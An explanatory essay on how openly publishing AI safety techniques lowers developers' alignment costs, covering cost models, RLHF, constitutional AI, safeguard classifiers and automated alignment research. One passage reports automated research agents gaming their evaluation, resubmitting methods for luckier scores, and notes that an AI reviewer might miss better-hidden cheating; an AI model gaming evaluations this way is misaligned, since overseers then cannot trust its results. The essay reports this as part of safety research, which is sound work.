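# Openly sharing AI safety techniques to lower every developer's alignment costs

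## What does it mean to share safety techniques, and why might it help?

AI safety techniques are the training methods, safeguards, tools and tests that developers use to make an AI system behave as intended, or to check whether it does. Companies that train their own large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ researchers to invent these techniques. A company can keep a technique to itself, share it with a few competitors, or publish it for anyone to use.

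The case for publishing starts from what researchers call the alignment tax, which is the extra money, time and computation a developer spends, and the performance it gives up, to build a system that behaves as intended. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. If the tax is total, aligning the system makes it useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. They expect real cases to fall in between.

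OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a hypothetical company that has built an image-recognition model that performs very well. Its engineers have not yet properly checked how the model does in the real world, and the company knows it lacks full standards for testing what the model can do. Fearing that a competitor will reach its market first, it releases the model anyway and gambles that its limited in-house tests will catch any serious problems. The alignment tax here is the weeks of testing a careful release would have required, the engineers' wages for those weeks, and any customers lost in the meantime. If another firm had already published a good set of tests for image-recognition models, the careful release might have taken days, and the company would have had much less reason to skip it.

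### The argument, step by step

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say the costs of developing AI responsibly include collecting and curating data, testing, studying a system's likely effects on society and, in some cases, doing original research to make the system reliable. They also count indirect losses. A speed limit on a self-driving car makes it safer but less useful, and a company that refuses to build a facial-recognition system because it might undermine civil liberties gives up the revenue. If being first to market is valuable, delay may be the largest cost.

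When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut too. If they all do, they end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because every company would prefer that all take care, but each expects to lose if it takes care while others do not.

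They acknowledge that the strength of this pressure is uncertain. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but late entrants sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research. They also ask why drug companies, which benefit from speed too, do not generally race to the bottom. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. AI had little regulation of its own when they wrote, but it has more now, so the pressure is probably weaker in some places than their account suggests.

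Many companies can use the same knowledge at once, unlike other resources that safety work requires, such as chips. If twenty companies use the same test design, the twentieth benefits as much as the first. *Position* (2025) proposes that regulators require leading developers to release small, openly accessible counterparts of their large models. It calls these releases public goods because outsiders can build on the methods, datasets and tools that come with them.

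Markets tend to undersupply public goods because whoever makes one captures only part of its value. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, applies this to the prevention of human extinction, which he describes as a common good that no company has a proper incentive to invest in sufficiently. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes the point formally for more ordinary harms, such as toxic output and unqualified advice. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier's safety training benefits all of them, but the fees it can negotiate do not fully compensate it for that benefit, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes and concerns a supplier and its customers rather than rival developers, so it supports the argument for sharing only by analogy, though a close one.

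Once a developer has paid to invent a safety technique and published it, any number of competitors can use it. This lowers the cost of making AI safe for every developer, so one that takes precautions falls less far behind one that doesn't. Each developer still has to adapt the technique to its own models and keep paying to run it.

### Where the argument comes from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, supplied most of the framework. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* credits him with dividing responses to the tax into two kinds, and cites a talk he gave in April 2020. One is to pay the tax, by persuading developers to accept it or helping them coordinate so that they all do. The other is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align.

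*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* argues for reducing the cost of alignment. A developer who adopts a costly alignment technique alone will fall behind, so by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever is willing to accept the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation or international agreement might prevent this, but such coordination becomes harder as the cost of alignment rises. The paper sets research the demanding target of shrinking the fraction of resources devoted to alignment towards zero as systems grow more powerful.

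In the Arbital essay *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano guesses that there is a good chance society could handle a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but that it is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold gap. He estimates that in today's world, a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply its owners' share of influence by 30 to 1,000 within a decade. These are rough numbers from a simple model. If they are anywhere near right, a technique that takes safe systems from 10% to 90% of the efficiency of unsafe ones is very valuable even if some alignment tax remains, because informal norms and modest regulation could manage the remaining gap.

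Both essays are about inventing techniques that lower the alignment tax, which is different from sharing them. If the inventor keeps a technique secret, it lowers the tax for only one developer, quite possibly one that would have been careful anyway. The technique has to reach other developers to change what they do.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also explain why lower alignment costs might change a competitor's behaviour. They use "cooperate" to mean only that developers keep up an acceptable level of precaution, which they can do while competing as hard as ever on everything else.

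Their model is a simple game between two developers. Let *p* be the probability that one of them assigns to its competitor taking care. Let *a* be its payoff if both take care, *b* if it takes care alone, *c* if it skips care while the competitor does not, and *d* if neither takes care. Taking care is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 6, *b* is 1, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. Skipping care is then the better choice whatever the competitor does, so trusting the competitor to take care doesn't help. Then someone publishes a technique that makes care quicker. A developer that takes care alone loses less ground, so *b* rises to 3. One that skips care gains a smaller lead over a careful competitor, so *c* falls to 6. When both take care, both save money, so *a* rises to 7. With *d* still at 4, taking care is now the better choice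 for any developer that thinks its competitor is more likely than not to do the same. If a smaller saving had raised *b* only to 2, lowered *c* only to 7 and left *a* at 6, skipping care would have remained the better choice at every value of *p*.

The real situation is more complicated than the example, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Precaution comes in degrees, developers can misread one another, and they interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. Still, the researchers expect joint work on safety problems to improve the two payoffs that matter most in the example. In its summary of their work, OpenAI likewise concludes that making precautions cheaper and easier to implement would reduce the temptation to ignore them.

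### What developers can share, and with whom

Sharing takes several forms, and they spare a competitor different kinds of work.

| Form | What it contains | What a competitor saves |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | A description of a method and the results its inventors obtained | Much of the search for a method that works |
| Code | Working software for training, safeguarding or testing a model | Programming and debugging |
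| Training data | Examples of good and bad behaviour, or people's ratings of a model's answers | Collecting and labelling examples |
| Written behaviour rules | The principles a developer wants its model to follow | Drafting, and some of the argument over hard cases |
| Tests | Tasks and scoring methods that probe for dangerous abilities or unintended behaviour | Designing tests, and making results comparable |
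| Reports of failures | Accounts of accidents and near-misses | Making the same mistake |

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects the exchange of methods and metrics to speed up the adoption of techniques that work, avoid duplicated effort and raise the minimum standard across the industry. He also lists other ways to collaborate, including pooling computing power and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. A large part of the appeal of publishing techniques is that one developer can do it without anyone else's agreement, whereas a pause depends on every party keeping its word.

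Publishing a safety technique reaches the widest audience, including small companies, universities and developers in other countries, and it lets outsiders look for mistakes. It also reaches people who mean harm. A detailed account of how users got past a safeguard can help competitors prevent the same attack, but it can also help attackers repeat it, so a developer may prefer to show it only to selected competitors, in confidence. Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot that Felstead cites. Some information goes to governments. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them and report on them. Reporting to a government helps with oversight, but it lowers a competitor's costs only if the government passes on what it learns.

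Askell and colleagues favour more openness, within limits. They recommend sharing datasets for safety research and agreeing on common benchmarks. They also think a developer may reasonably withhold code tied to its private infrastructure, and should be wary of releasing personal data or systems that are easy to misuse.

### Three conditions

Sharing a safety technique makes AI safer only if the technique works, competitors adopt it, and they don't use all of the savings to develop AI faster.

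A safety technique that only seems to work does more harm when many developers use it. Christiano warns that many approaches to alignment will break down as AI systems become more powerful, and that systems exposed to the same changes in the world may fail together. If a dozen developers rely on the same published safeguard, a flaw in it affects all their products. Publication partly offsets this risk because more people can look for the flaw.

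Developers won't necessarily adopt a technique, even when it is freely available. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes adding synthetic data about well-behaved AI to a model's early training, argues that developers are more likely to implement a technique if it is simple to install and does little damage to the model's general abilities. The proposed method is designed to fit that description, since it adds data to an existing training mix and needs no new algorithm. The claim about adoption is sensible, but the paper did not measure it.

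The benefit also depends on what a developer does with the time and money it saves. If the image-recognition company was going to skip the tests, a free set that it runs is a clear gain. If it was going to spend six weeks testing anyway, the free set may let it launch a month earlier with the same degree of care. Most of the benefit therefore comes from developers that would otherwise have skipped safety work, and from careful ones that put some of the saving into more care. Cheaper inputs do not guarantee greater safety. In a formal race model, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that cheaper computing power can leave everyone less safe if safety gets harder fast enough as performance improves.

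### The rival view

Much safety work also makes AI more useful, so critics of sharing argue that publishing it mainly helps competitors advance. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), written for institutions that support alignment work, defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended, and treats it as important both commercially and for safety. By this definition, a chatbot that follows instructions and does not insult customers is better aligned, and it is also easier to sell. A developer that publishes the method for training such a chatbot helps its competitors improve their products, and perhaps earn more revenue to spend on more powerful models. Critics make this argument about the publication of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly.

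Supporters of sharing concede part of this. Askell and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume safety work adds less to a developer's speed than other investments would, so it could still add some. *Position* goes further and lists faster AI progress and lower barriers for new companies among the benefits of openness. Anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast will see those as drawbacks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats publishing safety findings and publishing capability findings as policies with different effects, but a single paper can easily contain both kinds of findings.

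The objection is strongest where the alignment tax is low or negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles, where safety and commercial success go together because people are unlikely to buy a vehicle that is not very safe. A manufacturer in that position already has strong reason to take care, so publishing its methods would add little safety while helping its rivals a good deal. Sharing has more to offer where a technique is a real burden on whoever uses it, but competitors have little reason to adopt a technique that remains a burden even when it is free to obtain. A test for a dangerous ability may avoid this problem if it is cheap to run, and it does nothing by itself to make a competitor's model more capable.

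## Which costs does sharing remove, and which remain?

A safety technique has three kinds of cost for a developer. The development cost is the one-off expense of inventing the technique and making it work. The adaptation cost is the one-off expense of fitting a known technique to the developer's own models. The running cost continues for as long as the developer uses the technique, and includes computation, delay, refused requests or lost performance.

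Publishing a technique removes most of the development cost for everyone else. It also removes part of the adaptation cost, and more if the inventor releases code and data with the paper. It doesn't reduce the running cost unless the inventor publishes a version that is cheaper to run.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then one of the leads of OpenAI's alignment team, divided the costs of alignment into three types. The performance tax is how much worse an aligned model performs than an unaligned one. The development tax covers researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between finishing a model's initial training and having a version aligned enough to release.

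The performance tax is a running cost. The development tax covers both inventing a technique and adapting it, and sharing spares a rival only the invention. Some of the delay comes from building the process the first time, and some returns with every new model. Leike reports that aligning GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about nine months, and that OpenAI could later produce a pretty good model within three because it reused data and code. A rival with the same data and code could presumably have saved some of that time too, but a paper alone would have saved it less. Leike also warns that the same techniques will stop working on more capable models, so the saving may not last.

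Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike gave 40%, which seems to count the original answer as well.) He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models, because their customers can switch easily.

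Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted, though Leike notes that the products differed in other ways. If OpenAI had shared its safeguards with those competitors for free, using the safeguards would still have interfered with some legitimate uses of their products.

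### A worked example

In this invented example, a safety method costs $20 million to develop, $4 million to adapt to a new company's models and $10 million a year to run. A rival plans to use it for three years. The right-hand column shows the same method with a running cost of $1 million a year.

| | $10m a year to run | $1m a year to run |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $20m | $20m |
| Adaptation | $4m | $4m |
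| Three years of running | $30m | $3m |
| Rival's bill if the method stays secret | $54m | $27m |
| Rival's bill if the inventor publishes it | $34m | $7m |
| Saving | 37% | 74% |

Publication saves the rival $20 million in both cases. But a company deciding whether to use the method will look at what it still has to pay, which is $34 million in one case and $7 million in the other. If the inventor also releases code that halves the adaptation cost, those amounts fall to $32 million and $5 million. The extra $2 million helps, but it hardly changes the decision in the more expensive case.

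Publishing a cheaper version of the method would save a rival more than publishing the original did. Suppose the rival already has the expensive method for free, and someone then publishes a version that costs $1 million a year to run. Over three years the rival saves $27 million, or $23 million if it has to pay for adaptation again.

The cost of running a safety method tends to grow with the number of users, while the cost of inventing it does not. Publishing the method should therefore save a small developer a larger share of the total cost than it saves a company with hundreds of millions of users.

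### Training cost: InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known early figures for how much computing alignment training takes. It describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using RLHF. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a full day. The largest InstructGPT model took another 60, or about 1.6% as much. A simpler version, trained only to imitate answers written by people, took 4.9.

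Besides paying for computation, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. If he is right, labor probably cost much more than computation. A rival with only the paper would still have had to pay its own contractors. Leike adds that most of the development cost does not depend on the model's size, so it is proportionally smaller for a developer whose models are very expensive.

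RLHF also lowered InstructGPT's scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages (HellaSwag) and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the RLHF stage. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still lower on DROP, on a later version of SQuAD and on translation. The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point. That worked less well, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered.

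This is a small example of a publication that lowers a running cost. Readers of the paper learned how to do RLHF and how to lose less performance when doing it. The remaining losses mattered less commercially than one would expect from the benchmarks, since Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size.

### Running cost: Constitutional Classifiers

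Running costs are easier to see in a safeguard that operates every time someone uses a model, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These AI models check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block material that could, for example, help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

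*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for practical use. A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer users. Anthropic's announcement of the paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so it probably affected chemists and their students most.

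A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that added only 27.8% as much computation as the earlier system. It replaced the two separate checks with a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together, which made the safeguard stronger but required 50% more computation. A small classifier now screens the traffic first and passes only about a tenth of it to the combined classifier. This screening, along with other improvements, produced the overall reduction.

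The last step was to replace the small classifier with a probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. This system adds 3.5% as much computation as the earlier one did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% of what the main model uses, down from 23.7%.

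The new system's reduction in computation is large and well supported, but its reduction in refusals is modest and harder to judge. Anthropic says the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic, an 87% drop from the original's 0.38%. However, the earlier figure was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of conversations, while the new one is the share of all queries refused, some of which may have deserved it. When Cunningham and colleagues list the systems side by side, the older one refuses 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is closer to a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

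A rival that copied the 2025 design would have used nearly a quarter more computation to produce its answers. With the method in the 2026 paper, it would use about 1% more, which would move it from the left-hand column of the invented example towards the right.

A rival developer would still have to do a good deal of work to adapt the system to its own models. A separate classifier can guard almost any model, but a probe reads the internal workings of one particular model, so each developer has to train its own and probably has to train another for each new model. The probe, though the cheaper design, may therefore be more expensive to adapt. Sharma and colleagues also say that they left out certain details to keep the system secure, so a rival would have to work those out. It would also need to test whatever it built. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat Anthropic's final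 version, and a good result in that test is weak evidence about another developer's copy.

### If machines can find the techniques

The case for sharing depends on safety techniques being expensive to invent. If an AI system could find one for a few hundred dollars, a rival would save very little by reading about it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far AI systems can already do this. The study first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more modest, and more accurate, since the study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. There were ten:

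- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a supplied source does not support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
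- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model on a single chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers threw out any method that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

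Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the ten failures that these ideas covered, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Researchers at leading companies,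 with more time and better equipment, might have done better than the people in the study.

Even so, the agents were far cheaper than people. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960. This excludes the cost of the chips used for training and the work of building and validating the tests.

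This probably makes sharing less important for a finished technique that fixes a familiar, measurable failure. But the agents relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an existing paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When they stopped the agents from reading one another's results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each of these was a single run, so the sizes are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that a developer could ignore other people's work and let its agents start from nothing. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from, however, made no difference.

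Automation also makes it worth sharing the tools that produce safety techniques. Anthropic released the software that runs these agents for others to use on their own models. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already released another agent that repairs safety failures with little human help. A rival that runs such a tool on its own model gets a technique already fitted to that model, so the tool reduces adaptation costs as well as development costs.

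A technique that works on one model may not work on another. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. They spent about $18,000 and closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could have achieved. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But when Anthropic tried the agents' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, there was no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so the result may be weak evidence about automated research in general. It does suggest that a rival developer cannot count on a method that worked on someone else's small model.

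Searching on the intended model seems more promising. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. They measured only the ten chosen failures and did not check whether the gains would persist after further training.

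This kind of search uses computation, which a developer cannot share by publishing. Half an hour on one chip costs little, but Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and each attempt to fix one could need many long runs. Companies with more chips will be able to try more ideas. A large developer may still be able to afford the computation. In Leike's example, alignment research done by AI would take 1% of a new system's development budget if the AI researcher were as efficient as an unaligned one. If aligning that researcher made it need eleven times the computation, the research would still take only 11% of the budget.

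Somebody also has to check the results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was crude, such as an agent resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. They caught it by having another copy of Claude review the agents' work, but they warn that this review might miss an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating.

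Honest mistakes could be worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks on which people and AI systems can overlook the same errors. The research could then look convincing but be wrong, leading a developer to release a dangerous model in the belief that it was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures with public tests. Even then, they needed several tests for each failure, because agents working towards a single test produced methods that did not generalise.

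Anthropic expects that evaluating ideas could replace thinking of them as the main constraint on alignment research. If so, developers will gain less from one another's finished techniques and more from one another's tests. Tests for new or rare failures would help most, because AI agents can't start work on those failures until someone has found a way to measure them.

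## How did RLHF and constitutional AI spread between developers?

RLHF and constitutional AI are useful test cases for the argument that sharing lowers everyone's costs. The companies that invented them published early, other developers adopted both, and later papers usually credit earlier ones. Readers can therefore trace roughly who adopted each technique and how long it took them.

### How RLHF works

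A language model's original training teaches it only to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind. RLHF makes the model more likely to give the answers people want. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with a three-step version of RLHF that became the standard.

In the first step of RLHF, people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. InstructGPT's training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, the model produces several answers to each prompt in a larger set, and people rank the answers. The developer uses the rankings to train a separate reward model to score answers to a given prompt. In the third step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is affordable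 because nobody has to read the answers in the third step.

The scores are predictions about people's choices. If one answer scores *s* and another scores *t*, the probability that a person prefers the first is

*P* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*t*)).

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took this formula from older statistical work on paired comparisons. They liken it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a three-point gap gives 95%. If the person chose the second answer instead, training would lower the first score and raise the second.

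The reward model has seen only the kinds of answers that people ranked, so it can give high scores to strange answers that nobody would like. To stop the language model from drifting towards these, developers subtract a penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the full reward as

*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ),

where *r* is the reward model's score, ρ is the probability that the original model would give this answer, and π is the probability that the model in training gives it. If the two probabilities are the same, the penalty is zero. The developer chooses β, which sets how much drifting costs.

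Suppose only two answers are possible, scoring 2 and 1, and the original model gives each half the time. With no penalty, the model would learn to give the higher-scoring answer every time. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 1, it would best balance score and penalty by giving that answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, the figure rises to 88%. Ziegler and colleagues expected that a model rewarded only for cheerful writing, with no penalty, would learn to write incoherent text.

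### How constitutional AI works

RLHF usually needs tens of thousands of human judgements, and a developer that changes its standard for a good answer may have to collect new ones. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model make the judgements about harm instead, guided by short written principles. They wrote 16 principles for each of the method's two stages.

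The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will also help with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it criticises the reply on privacy and legal grounds. When they instruct it to rewrite the reply, it advises against hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model, and drew a principle at random for each round. Finally, they trained a model on the revised replies and ordinary helpful answers.

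In the second stage, the model from the first stage produces two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model chooses between them using one of the principles, such as preferring the answer a wise and ethical person would more likely give. These choices replace the human rankings for harm, and the rest of the process is the same as RLHF. Bai and colleagues still used 135,296 human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful.

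In tests with paid raters, the resulting models were less harmful than equally helpful RLHF models and almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because the human rankings used to train the RLHF models came from a period when raters often rewarded evasive refusals, while raters in the new tests were told to prefer answers that explained the problem.

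Developers who copy the method may also be able to simplify it and get nearly the same results. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate, and for large models, skipping them and going straight to the rewrite made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores. Using more principles didn't noticeably change those scores either, though Bai and colleagues thought it made the revised answers more varied.

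### How RLHF reached commercial products

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, so two developers had RLHF from the start. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues wanted to make AI useful for tasks whose goals are hard to specify, and they cited concerns about systems that pursue the wrong objectives.

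In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. The 2017 paper therefore gave other developers both a method and evidence that it was worth trying.

The first results with language models were mixed. Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. With 5,000 human comparisons, they trained it to continue a story in a chosen style. With 60,000, they trained it to summarise, but it mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the original, perhaps because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. OpenAI released code, small trained models and some of the human judgements.

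A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and supervised the raters more closely. People preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. OpenAI released the 64,832 comparisons behind this result. Stiennon and colleagues say that long-term safety was part of their motivation, because more powerful systems will make mistakes that are harder to spot than a bad summary. But the method would also interest a company with no concern for safety, because it let a small model outperform one ten times its size.

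InstructGPT followed in 2022, five years after the first paper. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless, but the one they built still followed harmful instructions in most cases. They presented RLHF as a technique with a low alignment tax.

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described Anthropic's version. Anthropic collected one set of conversations in which raters looked for help and another in which they tried to provoke harmful replies. It published the first set with the paper and the second later. The researchers hoped that releasing such data would become standard practice. They also found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests but mostly raised those of large models. They concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without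 alignment training.

### Papers or people?

Anthropic knew RLHF because some of its staff had developed the method at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF and Anthropic's 2022 one. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic by the time the InstructGPT paper came out. Anthropic's paper followed a month later, which was too soon for it to have learned the method from InstructGPT and then built its own system.

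Other researchers took the same knowledge elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving started the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, then left for DeepMind, where he co-wrote the 2022 paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind, where he had worked on the 2017 paper, to OpenAI, where he took over Christiano's team in 2021. Christiano left to found the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and Anthropic's constitutional AI paper thanks him for discussions.

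A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that when ChatGPT launched in late 2022, the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which shouldn't count because it shared so many people with OpenAI. The comment overlooks DeepMind's Sparrow, but Sparrow is a similar case because Irving had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. The early spread of RLHF among the three leading companies is therefore weak evidence that publishing a technique leads other developers to adopt it.

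People who change jobs bring knowledge that papers tend to leave out. Christiano says his colleagues had to build a lot of software for handling large language models for the 2019 project. Stiennon and colleagues got better data partly by answering raters' questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. A reader can learn that this helped, but someone who had spent a year in the chat room would know much more about how to do it. Publication probably helped people who moved too, since they were free to use at their new employer whatever their old one had published.

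### Open tools and a cheaper substitute

The next step is easier to credit to publication. TRL, a free library for training language models with RLHF, began in 2020 with training code based on the method of Ziegler and colleagues. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, later took it over. Developers who used TRL did not have to write the hardest part of the software themselves.

Meta adopted RLHF for Llama 2, a family of models it released in July 2023, 16 months after the InstructGPT paper. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained partly on comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. This is one of the clearest cases of a major developer using a competitor's shared alignment data. However, Meta also collected about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, while Anthropic's harmlessness set supplied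 about 44,000, so Meta didn't have to find a method but still had to do most of the labelling.

Two months before Llama 2, researchers at Stanford had found a way to do without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called it direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It relies on the fact that the best balance between score and penalty has a known mathematical form, in which the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

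ρ × exp(*r*/β).

In the two-answer example, with β at 1, this produces the split of 73% to 27%. The formula also works in reverse. If training has changed the probabilities of two answers from ρ₁ and ρ₂ to π₁ and π₂, the gap between their scores must be

β × (log(π₁/ρ₁) − log(π₂/ρ₂)).

The preference formula turns this gap into a prediction of what people will choose, using only the language model's own probabilities. A developer can then adjust the model until its predictions match the human comparisons. In the example, a model that has moved from an even split to 73% and 27% predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first answer. If 73% do, the model needs no further adjustment.

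DPO still needs people, or another model, to compare answers. But the developer no longer has to train a reward model, or repeatedly generate and score new answers, so DPO takes less computation and is simpler to set up. Meta switched to it for Llama 3 in 2024, about a year after a university published it as an improvement on the companies' method. Meta reported that DPO took less computation on large models than the usual RLHF algorithm and worked better.

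### Constitutional AI in other developers' models

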